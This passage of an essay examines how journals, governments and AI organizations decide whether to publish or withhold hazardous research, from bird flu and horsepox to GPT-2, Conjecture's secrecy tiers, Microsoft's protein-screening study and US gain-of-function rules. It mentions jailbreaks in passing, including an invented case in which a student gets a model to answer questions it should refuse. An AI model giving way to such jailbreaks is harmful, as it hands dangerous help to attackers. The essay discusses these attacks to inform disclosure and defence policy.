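In January 2003, a group of journal editors met with scientists and government officials to discuss research that might help terrorists. Their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) accepted that some information is too dangerous to publish, although the group could not capture it "with lists or definitions." The editors agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their potential benefit to society.

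Scientific journals have rarely given manuscripts an extra security review. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that only 3 of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals received one. *Nature*'s publisher flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none of them on security grounds. In 2015 and 2016, *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six papers and again rejected none on those grounds. Harris counted six manuscripts that the US government had sent to its advisory board in more than a decade, including the two bird flu papers.

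Harris knew of only two rejections, and Nightingale describes both in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*. An editor told a 2008 meeting that her journal had rejected one manuscript about hiding smallpox from standard tests and another that modeled anthrax attacks. The smallpox manuscript appeared elsewhere after its author refused to change it to the editor's satisfaction. In 2005, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a study of how an attacker could poison the milk supply, although US health officials had asked it not to. The journal argued that open inquiry ultimately makes people safer.

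These figures may mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that editors don't recognize them. Harris cites a 2011 survey in which only 11 of 127 editors said their journal had a written policy on dual-use research. She also cites British researchers who held seminars with some 3,000 life scientists and found that very few had considered how others might misuse their work. Rappert thinks it remarkable that screening found so little after the United States had added billions of dollars to biodefense research, much of it for work likely to cause concern. But the second NIH study found nothing readily usable for harm, even after a deliberate search. Journals could help settle the question by having security experts recheck a sample of the papers that passed.

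### Horsepox and mirror life

Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before health workers eradicated it. By the summer of 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta had made infectious horsepox using DNA ordered from a commercial firm. A private company sponsored the work because it hoped to develop a vaccine.

Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017) reported that two leading journals had rejected the paper. Critics also wrote to journals urging them not to publish it, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, so the rejections did not keep the method secret.

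Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the horsepox paper's techniques apply directly to recreating smallpox. Evans replied, in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." But Noyce and Evans later wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that the work showed that probably no virus is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. Both statements can be true, because experts may already have known each technique, while the demonstration showed everyone else that the techniques work on a virus this large. In Bostrom's terms, the work posed a sizable idea hazard even if the data hazard was small.

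Journals saw the paper only after the virus had been made, when it was too late to ask whether anyone needed to make it. Seth Lederman, whose company sponsored the project, told NPR that he would not have been interested if he had known that a natural sample was available. Michigan Public (2018) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had one, and that Evans had traced it there in 2014. Koblentz (2018) argued in *A critical analysis of the scientific and commercial rationales* that an independent group with varied expertise should have examined the case for the project. US government policy did not require such a review because it covered only institutions that received federal money.

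Scientists considered the danger of mirror life much earlier. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in natural bacteria. Nobody has made them, but some biologists had seen them as a long-term goal. A group of scientists began to worry that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria. They first discussed the problem privately with experts in several fields. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that they had started out skeptical of the danger. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so without compelling evidence that this would be safe.

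The group that warned about mirror bacteria first discussed the problem privately, which gave it a chance to find mistakes before alarming anyone. Publishing the warning could still draw attackers' attention to the danger, but the group thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, so attackers could not soon act on it. The group also did not know who many of the scientists and funders who needed the warning were, so it could not have reached them privately. By contrast, attackers can use a working jailbreak immediately, and the finder usually knows which company needs to fix it.

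### GPT-2 and what followed

AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites, where no journal editor can block it. OpenAI therefore had to design its own process when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest one.

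OpenAI released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young computer scientists had built and released their own copy. The staged release gave outside researchers several months to study how people might abuse the model. But the lack of strong evidence of misuse could mean either that the delay had worked or that the model had never been very dangerous, so it did not show whether the caution had been necessary.

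OpenAI kept later models more closed. In 2020, it offered access to GPT-3 through its own servers instead of releasing the weights. GPT-3's release probably still helped others build similar models sooner, partly by generating publicity, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how several fields handle dangerous information. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications." In August 2025, the company again released the weights of a large language model, after its staff had trained versions of the model for misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it.

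### Current policies at AI organizations

Few AI organizations have published detailed rules for reviewing their own research. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expects to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but expects sharing safety and policy research to become more important. The charter does not specify who decides what to publish or how an author can appeal.

Anthropic reviews each release case by case and treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, according to a description by its staff. Reviewers weigh the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because of this risk, as Wasil and colleagues note. Difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards. The company does not appear to have published the full procedure, and the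 description leaves unclear how reviewers treat a finding that poses no danger to the public but would help a rival or embarrass Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's policy is known mainly through the press. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its vetting and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Current and former staff, most of them speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini model look bad.

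Britain's AI Security Institute said in early 2024 that it keeps the details of its testing methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and that it publishes selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. When it published test results that May, it identified the models only by color. This protected the companies' reputations but prevented customers from learning which model had the weakest safeguards.

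Smaller organizations have adopted some of the most restrictive rules. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, began keeping its results internal unless staff specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected a safety benefit. It has since turned mainly to public communication and policy. Conjecture, a London AI company, published a policy in 2022 that sorts projects into public, private and secret, with different rules for who may know about each. This kind of policy lets researchers decide how to handle a project before they have a paper they badly want to publish.

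An organization can also publish a result without promoting it. This may suit a finding that would benefit from expert scrutiny but might speed up dangerous work if it became widely known. So many AI papers appear that an unpromoted one may get little notice. But trying to keep a result quiet may draw attention to it, as the British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* did for that book.

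Wasil and colleagues propose a more formal process. Before publishing, researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks, and a board drawn from the company's safety and security teams would review the answers. Researchers would store withheld findings in a private, time-stamped repository. They could later use the time stamp to prove they made a discovery first, which would remove one reason to rush to publish.

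### Conflicts of interest

Harris argues that everyone involved in biology's reviews has a stake in publishing. Researchers need papers, editors value openness, and colleagues at the same institution may hesitate to get in the way of each other's projects. Funding agencies may not want to restrict work they have paid for. Even the national advisory board has a conflict of interest, because NIH staffs and funds the board and also sponsors much of the research the board might review.

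At an AI company, the reviewers usually work for the same employer as the authors, and that employer may gain from either publishing or withholding a finding. Wasil and colleagues observed that publishing helps companies attract investors and talented researchers. Secrecy protects a company's lead. The company's own review may therefore be too willing to publish an impressive capability and too reluctant to publish a flaw in one of its products. Including safety staff helps with the first problem but does less for the second if their managers can overrule them.

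Outsiders also have little evidence to judge these reviews by. *Nature*'s publisher disclosed how many papers it had flagged and rejected, but leading AI companies do not routinely publish comparable figures. A company could report how many papers it delayed or withheld each year, and the general reasons, without revealing what was in the papers.

The National Academies found that journals had no shared policy on dual-use research, and AI organizations don't have one either. Requiring authors to consult senior colleagues reduces the unilateralist's curse within an organization but not between organizations. A common standard would help, but organizations that keep their criteria secret can't easily agree on one.

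Commercial and safety motives are hardest to tell apart when both favor the same decision, as they did in Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment. But if a company publishes reassuring safety results and withholds alarming ones that would not help an attacker, it is probably protecting its reputation.

Companies could also record a separate reason for each thing they withhold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires something similar for the safety documents that large developers must publish. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The requirement does not cover ordinary research papers, which a company can withhold without disclosing that they exist.

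## Need-to-know access

Under need-to-know access, an organization gives information only to people whose work requires it. A reviewer who decides that a finding is too dangerous to publish still has to decide who else should see it, because a company can't fix a jailbreak without the details, and a researcher building a defense may need some of them. Britain's Ministry of Defence handles classified material this way, backed by security vetting and criminal law, while AI safety organizations mostly have to rely on contracts and reputations.

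### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture expected its safety research to turn up ways of making AI more powerful, and its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) set out how staff should keep those discoveries from spreading. The policy covered only information that could speed up AI capabilities, and it expressly excluded anything that would merely embarrass the company. The obvious examples were code and techniques that train models faster. Staff also had to conceal that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because revealing this might draw attention to the technique.

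Conjecture staff marked every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals, inside or outside the company, could know about a secret project. A private project could be shared with whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organization. The company advised staff to use this level sparingly because nobody could keep track of exactly who had heard what. Anyone could hear about a public project.

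Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Conjecture admitted that the document was itself a minor security risk, presumably because a thief could use it to find out whom to approach. The company usually assigned secrecy levels to whole projects instead of single ideas because this was easier to keep track of, although it also hid some harmless information.

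Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, served as coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify refusing. Any technical project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities was supposed to start secret.

Suppose Maria, who worked on a secret project, wanted to bring in her colleague Tom. She would first discuss it with the project's leader and then tell everyone on the list, so that they could object. If anyone objected, Leahy decided whether Tom could join. He could also veto Tom without an objection, but was supposed to do so only if he knew something about Tom that the others didn't.

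At Conjecture, every project member and the coordinator had to agree before a secret project became private. Publishing a private project required the consent of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Staff could move a public project back to secret, but Conjecture warned that hiding it might attract attention and told them to assume that anything already shared could not be made secret again.

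Conjecture posted a longer version, *Internal Infohazard Policy*, on an online forum, where several readers criticized these rules. One pointed out that vetoes made a secret harder to declassify as more people learned it. Another reader, from the organization that runs the LessWrong forum, warned that consulting outsiders could stretch a decision from days to months, and suggested giving them a deadline of about a month. The same reader wanted a second person to know every secret, so that Leahy would have someone to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

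On a joint project with another organization, each side's coordinator had access, and the two sides were to agree on someone they both trusted to settle disputes over release. Conjecture hoped that organizations with similar rules could speak more freely to each other, because both would know what they could repeat and to whom. It acknowledged that this trust rested mainly on the threat of a ruined reputation. In a small field that threat is serious, but only if people can work out who leaked the information.

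Conjecture's policy was to fire anyone who leaked deliberately, including executives. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case the next executive in line would decide. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly. It also recognized that secrecy is lonely, especially for young employees whose friends are mostly colleagues, and that stressed people are more likely to talk, so it considered giving people some work they could discuss and adding a confidant who would know a project only in outline.

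The policy required employees to be open about having secrets if someone asked them directly, but the accompanying advice was that avoiding any hint of a hazard was usually easier and safer. An employee whose friend asks about work over dinner can't easily do both. One reader suggested preparing approved answers in advance, so that employees would not have to judge on the spot what a reply might reveal.

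Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, and a reader asked for a progress report after six months. The written rules show what the company intended but not how closely its staff followed them, so they are more useful as a design for others to adapt than as evidence that the design works.

### How quickly a secret leaks

Conjecture justified its short lists with some arithmetic. If each of *n* people has probability *p* of keeping a secret, the probability that all of them keep it is

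*p*^*n*

With 30 people, this comes to 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable, and only 4% if each is 90% reliable. The company concluded that secrets shared with all its staff would leak. Applying the same formula to smaller groups shows how much a short list helps:

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
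| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

The formula assumes that people leak independently, which Conjecture did not mention. Colleagues share habits, friends and software, so their lapses tend to coincide. If each of 30 people has a 90% chance of keeping a secret, it survives 4% of the time when their lapses are independent and 90% of the time in the extreme case where they either all keep it or all leak it. The figure for a real team is probably somewhere in between.

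The formula also leaves out time. If five people each have a 95% chance of keeping a secret in any given year, the chance that all five keep it is 77% over one year but only 28% over five. *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, an online essay, goes further, arguing that a secret is stable only if nobody, one person or everybody knows it.

Most jailbreaks need to stay private only until the developer has blocked them. Information about pathogens stays dangerous for much longer, so the chance that it will eventually leak is a more serious objection to relying on secrecy.

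The arithmetic also leaves out the drawbacks of a short list. Conjecture itself wrote that most ideas are useful mainly because they help other people think, and that researchers do better work when they can ask many people about it. Someone left off the list might have spotted a mistake. Even so, 30 people is a lot for a secret that could do serious harm, and most teams could probably cut their lists well below that without losing much advice.

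### Reporting tiers for biological evaluations

Conjecture mostly graded whole projects, while the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, grades each part of an evaluation separately. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum based the tiers on discussions among its member companies and outside experts.

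| Who may see it | Parts of the evaluation |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; field of biology; general method; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| Trusted networks | Full threat model\*; detailed methods; detailed results and their interpretation\*; how testers enhanced the model\* |
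| Those responsible for managing the risk | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private test sets |

\* The tier may change depending on the result.

A full threat model describes in detail who might cause what harm, and how. Trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers, important suppliers and intermediaries such as the Forum. The most restricted tier is for those who need the information to make a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency.

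In an invented example of how the tiers would apply, an evaluator gives 60 biology students harmless laboratory problems. Half use Heron, an imaginary model already on sale, and the other half use only a search engine. The students with Heron solve 70% of the problems and the others solve 45%. During the study, one student finds a jailbreak that makes Heron answer questions it should refuse.

The evaluator can tell the public that it ran a controlled trial on whether an AI model helps students solve laboratory problems. It can describe the students' training and publish a sample problem with any sensitive detail removed. It can also report the two scores, how it calculated them and the overall level of risk. It should add that 60 students is a small sample and that results on harmless problems may be a poor predictor of results on dangerous ones.

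A trusted network would also learn which kinds of attacker the evaluator had in mind, and which problems Heron had helped with most. The evaluator would give the jailbreak only to Heron's developer and perhaps a government agency. It could tell the trusted network that some model had a serious weakness, without naming the model or the method. The Forum allows wider sharing once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period, such as 12 months. The developer may have replaced Heron twice in that time.

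It is harder to decide whether to name Heron publicly. The Forum favors naming a model that people can already use, because outside experts may then help fix the problem. But it also advises against identifying a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, and Heron fits both descriptions. The sensible course is probably to publish the study without naming Heron and add the name once the jailbreak no longer works.

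The result can also change the other decisions. If both groups of students had scored 45%, Heron's developer might cite the study as evidence that the model was safe. Some experts the Forum consulted thought evaluators should publish more in such cases, because a reassuring result is less hazardous and outsiders need to check it. If Heron had instead crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

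Withholding sensitive findings makes sense for each evaluation on its own, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the most dangerous models. Readers may also learn to infer dangerous results from omissions, such as when a developer that usually publishes ten pages about its biology tests publishes only one paragraph. Publishing the same basic items after every evaluation would reveal less.

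The experts also disagreed about how much to publish on model enhancements, the extra tools or training that testers often give a model to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Many wanted testers to publish the details, because without them a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model is incapable or that the testers made little effort. Others worried that the details would show attackers how to get more out of a model. Because there was no consensus, the Forum put the details in the middle tier, but suggested that testers could publish how many hours they spent or what general kinds of tools they used.

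Some of the grading protects commercial interests. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include proprietary concerns as well as the risk of misuse. The Forum also doesn't say who decides which researchers to trust, or how anyone outside the network could apply to join. Those gaps matter because the middle tier contains most of what an independent scientist would need to check a developer's claim.

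### Microsoft's withheld data

Companies that make DNA to order check each order for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the companies' screening software failed to recognize them. They worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins. Because the software's makers could fix the problem, the researchers treated it like a flaw in a computer program and told only a few companies and government officials.

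*The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team worked with four DNA-synthesis companies to test and patch the screening software. The patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work. Around July 2024, the team disclosed the problem and the fix to the industry's international consortium, which has more than 40 members. *Science* published the full study in October 2025.

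On a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the main screening systems had a first patch within two weeks, but that the team then spent at least a year and a half deciding what to release and how. Some experts told the team never to share this kind of information, while others said that nobody could build defenses without it. When the team submitted a version with sensitive details removed, *Science*'s peer reviewers asked it to restore some of them.

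The team published the paper and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, explained on the podcast that they graded each item by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, compared with what that person could already do using public tools. They judged that the redesigned sequences might help a little, the sequences together with the screening results would help more, and the complete software might help most. Whatever made no real difference to the risk could go in the paper. The published version contained much more than a draft the team had posted in December 2024.

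In the process that Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes, applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. According to Alexanian, someone without a recognized institution can still apply if they have a good explanation, and the committee is meant to look for reasons to exclude people instead of making them prove exceptional merit. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake.

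This arrangement avoids the main failure of the H5N1 bird flu case, in which the US government never found a workable way to share the redacted details. *Science* accepted the Microsoft paper only after someone had agreed to hold the data and decide who could see it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the program indefinitely. The rules allow IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and to hand the job to another trusted organization if it has to close. The team has since used the system again for a follow-up study. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) directs readers to IBBIS for the data.

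One weakness is that IBBIS's technical lead, Alexanian, is an author of both papers. A scientist who suspects the papers are wrong must therefore request the evidence from an organization with a stake in their being right. Keeping the papers' authors off the committee would reduce this conflict of interest, as would letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside IBBIS.

Another criticism is that this kind of screening is a weak defense that depends on secrecy. An expert told Science Media Centre Spain that withholding the software was further evidence of that weakness. The researchers accept that screening has limits, and Wittmann called it one of many lines of defense that are needed. Later laboratory work suggests that the immediate danger was smaller than it first appeared. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins in *Experimental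 Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They concluded that current tools could not reliably alter a protein so that it escaped detection and still worked.

That result weakens the case for withholding the data today, although the tools will improve. It is also a good reason to set a review date for each restriction, because a power to declassify is of little use if nobody is responsible for using it.

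Others want to control access to the AI tools as well as the data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes stricter limits for riskier tools, partly to allow oversight of how people use them. But a journal can impose conditions only on people who want to publish in it. One speaker told the National Academies that many people building these tools don't care about publications, and that some just post their models on their own websites.

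### Complaints from inside biosecurity

Biosecurity researchers have followed these practices for longer than AI researchers, and some think secrecy has damaged their field. Many of the complaints come from younger members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing pandemics.

One study found that newcomers can't learn the rules about what is too dangerous to discuss, because the best way to teach them would be with examples that cautious experts won't share. Newcomers therefore defer to senior colleagues without understanding their reasons. One researcher complained that junior people focus on a few approved ideas, such as stockpiling protective equipment or killing germs with ultraviolet light, and rarely explore others that might work as well.

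Written guidance helps, even if it errs on the side of caution. Conjecture gave its staff worked examples that revealed nothing dangerous. In one, a stranger at a social event describes an exciting idea that resembles the employee's secret project, and the two may never meet again. The employee should listen but say nothing about the project, because getting permission takes time and the policy makes no exception for missed opportunities. RAND, a research institute, has developed a working paper to help institutions assess biological information hazards, since many have no systematic way to do so. Critics have also suggested a moderated private forum and a trusted person whom newcomers could text with questions.

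But procedural guidance doesn't define which information is too hazardous to share. Conjecture listed five examples and left other cases to its project leaders and coordinator. Senior biosecurity experts also disagree about what to withhold, as members of the US advisory board did over Fouchier's bird flu paper. A researcher who asks a cautious expert for advice may withhold a finding that another expert would have told them to publish.

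The Microsoft team's test, which compares each item with what attackers can already do, narrows this disagreement but doesn't remove it. Two experts who will never agree on whether biology should be open may still agree that a particular table adds nothing to the textbooks. They can also write down their reasoning, so that the next person to ask gets an explanation along with the decision.

Critics also object that access depends on whom you know. Some in the effective altruism community say that a single large funder's staff act as gatekeepers and are too busy to explain their thinking to everyone who might benefit from it. AI safety has had the same tendency. When Conjecture named four trusted outsiders it might consult about publishing, all were well-known figures in the same small community. People who share friends and assumptions are likely to share blind spots, and a talented researcher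 in another country may never meet anyone in that community.

A formal application process such as IBBIS's is fairer than sharing through personal contacts, because applicants need a reason instead of an introduction. It still favors people at established institutions, who have less explaining to do. It is also slower than calling someone you trust, which is a drawback if attackers are already using a jailbreak. Organizations could use personal contacts for urgent warnings and a formal process for everything else, as long as they record whom they told.

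The most serious complaint is that outsiders can't check claims based on secret evidence. For example, some biosecurity advocates want governments to stockpile powered respirators. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and they would last only about five years. A finance minister would reasonably ask which diseases could justify that expense and why cheaper masks wouldn't do. Advocates who consider the answers too dangerous to share are asking for a great deal of trust. One professor broadly sympathetic to the movement couldn't see how its members expected to solve a problem without being able to discuss it.

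Graded access lets some outsiders check the evidence, and publishing more of it persuades others. Alexanian said on the Microsoft Research podcast that protein designers found the team's draft much more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, many of which contained little data. This is only her account of some conversations, but it fits the finance minister's problem well.

Much of the secrecy may also come from ordinary obstacles rather than danger. A biosecurity grantmaker who responded to the complaints thought their own organization could share much more if it dealt with lack of time, donor relations and concerns about public image. If that is typical, organizations could answer many of their critics without releasing anything hazardous.

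Restrictions would also slow legitimate researchers, which would do the most harm during an outbreak. A recent proposal would sort biological data into five levels, with stricter controls on the data most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that such a system might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including work on how mutations helped it enter cells and evade antibodies. Vaccine developers needed that information quickly. Approving researchers before an emergency would avoid some of the delay, but it would not help scientists from other fields who had not thought to apply.

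## Oversight committees

A standing oversight committee can review a proposal while a safer experiment is still possible. A researcher who phones a trusted expert about a worrying result gets only one person's opinion, usually after the work is finished. A committee can also keep a record of its decisions, so that researchers with similar findings get the same answer or an explanation of the difference. Outsiders can hold the committee responsible for those decisions, whereas it is hard to say who made a decision when several colleagues each gave informal advice.

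American biologists have worked under such committees for nearly 50 years. The US government rebuilt much of the system in 2025 and 2026. AI safety organizations that want their own committee can learn from both the old system and the trouble of replacing it.

### Biosafety committees

An institution that does genetic engineering with NIH money must have an institutional biosafety committee. NIH requires at least five members, including at least two with no other tie to the institution. Researchers need the committee's approval before they start riskier experiments. The committee mainly considers whether a germ could infect a worker or escape from the laboratory, rather than whether somebody could misuse the published results.

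These committees now work fairly openly. NIH began posting their membership in June 2025 and expects institutions to publish the committees' minutes, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes.

In August 2026, NIH proposed to replace the guidelines behind this system. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) would extend them from genetic engineering to all laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. Instead of registering their committees every year, institutions would promise in writing to follow the policy and renew that promise every four years (NIH comparison table, 2026). NIH stopped taking comments on October 19 and was still considering the draft in mid-November, so the old guidelines continued to apply.

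### Dual-use reviews from 2012 to 2025

The government created separate reviews to deal with misuse. In 2014, a second policy made universities responsible for part of the screening that funding agencies had done since 2012. That year, the Obama administration also paused funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2017, the first Trump administration let funding resume, provided that a panel in the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments (Reason, 2025).

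A university with one flu project might therefore have to consult the biosafety guidelines, two dual-use policies and the 2017 framework. In 2024, the Biden administration issued a single policy, effective May 6, 2025, to merge the dual-use rules with the 2017 review. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing the new policy within 120 days.

The University of Maine told its staff that, under the order, NIH would also end its support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" or places with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy took effect. The government issued that policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

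### The rules in December 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." Work with a biological agent meets this definition if it has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection against it, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms also counts. Research that might fit the definition can go ahead only after a national body has reviewed it.

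Suppose a university team wants federal money to study how a bird virus adapts to new hosts:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research, and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it might be, the researcher and a university panel of at least five experts analyze the risks and benefits before applying. The panel's members must have no conflict of interest.
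3. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.
4. If the funding agency is interested, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the banned category, and sends both to the national review body.
5. The review body makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days, or within 30 if the case is urgent. The agency decides.

The university panel then checks the project at least once a year. If the virus has become more transmissible in a way that might meet the definition, the team must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This second check is valuable because reviewers can't predict every result from a proposal, as the mousepox experiment showed.

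The policy counts information hazards as possible harms, and a project's safety plan can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. But the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A team could use AI to design a dangerous virus and would not need a review until it proposed to make the virus.

The policy is in force, but in mid-November researchers still couldn't use the new approval route. Counting from July 20, the national review body was due by October 18 and the agencies' guidance by November 17. (Elsewhere the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline.) NIH announced in July that the projects it had flagged would stay paused until the review body and the guidance were in place. Harvard, in a list with entries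 up to November 16, was still advising institutions to watch for the guidance. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own panels. Unless the agencies have caught up since, potentially dangerous projects can't be approved, because the old route has closed and the new one isn't ready.

### How well biology's committees judge

Consistency between committees is hard to measure because two of them seldom review the same project. Agreement within a committee is easier to observe, and the national biosecurity board's 12–6 split over one of the bird flu papers is not encouraging. A simple test of consistency between committees would be to send the same invented proposals to 20 university panels and compare their answers.

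The panel that the health department set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. Very risky experiments may be rare, but the panel also depended on funding agencies to refer projects to it. Critics cited in Reason have long argued that the government's policies failed to restrict the most dangerous work.

The 2025 suspensions may have been too broad. About half of the 40 projects the government paused concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

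Even careful reviewers will mostly flag harmless work if dangerous work is rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and reviewers catch 90% of those but wrongly flag 3% of the rest. They will flag about 309 proposals, of which only nine are dangerous. The first screening is useful only if a second group quickly clears the other 300. Pausing everything on the list for more than a year, as the US government did, means that each false alarm seriously sets back harmless work.

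The 2026 policy gives researchers good reason to flag even more. Someone who fails to recognize and report an unexpectedly dangerous result can lose federal funding for up to five years, even if the mistake was honest. The national body can also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not covered. These audits are an improvement because they can show how many dangerous projects the system misses. The body must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which could eventually supply the evidence that earlier reviews lacked.

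Researchers disagree about whether the new policy will be too strict. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that it could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad definitions would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The society represents many of the scientists whose funding is at stake, but Lipsitch's complaint is harder to attribute to self-interest.

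### Safety boards inside AI companies

AI companies have internal committees too. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews research and projects against the company's principles.

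An AI company's oversight committee can act faster than a federal panel and see confidential details without negotiating access. It can also consider a project before it begins, if management allows it. But the company can usually choose the committee's members, decide which questions reach it and keep its reasoning private, so the committee has the same conflict of interest as the company's own publication reviewers. A university biosafety committee, by comparison, has members from outside the institution, follows federal rules and is supposed to publish its minutes.

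### The cryptography findings of 2026

Companies can also ask outsiders to assess a particular finding, as Anthropic did in November 2026 with research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but the US standards agency, NIST, has already approved post-quantum standards to replace this encryption. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

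Anthropic had published some earlier findings with little controversy. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted in July, described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. Green (2026), a cryptographer, pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* that anyone could verify the HAWK attack by running the code. Subtler results often need human experts to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means, even when a computer has checked the proof.

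The lattice results were of the subtler kind. Anthropic sent them to several cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The same day, the cryptographers released the Cryptography Incident Review Group's (CIRG's) *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG is a new panel whose 21 listed members serve in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's main result was a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. If *n* measures the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the attack's running time is

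*n*^O(log *n*)

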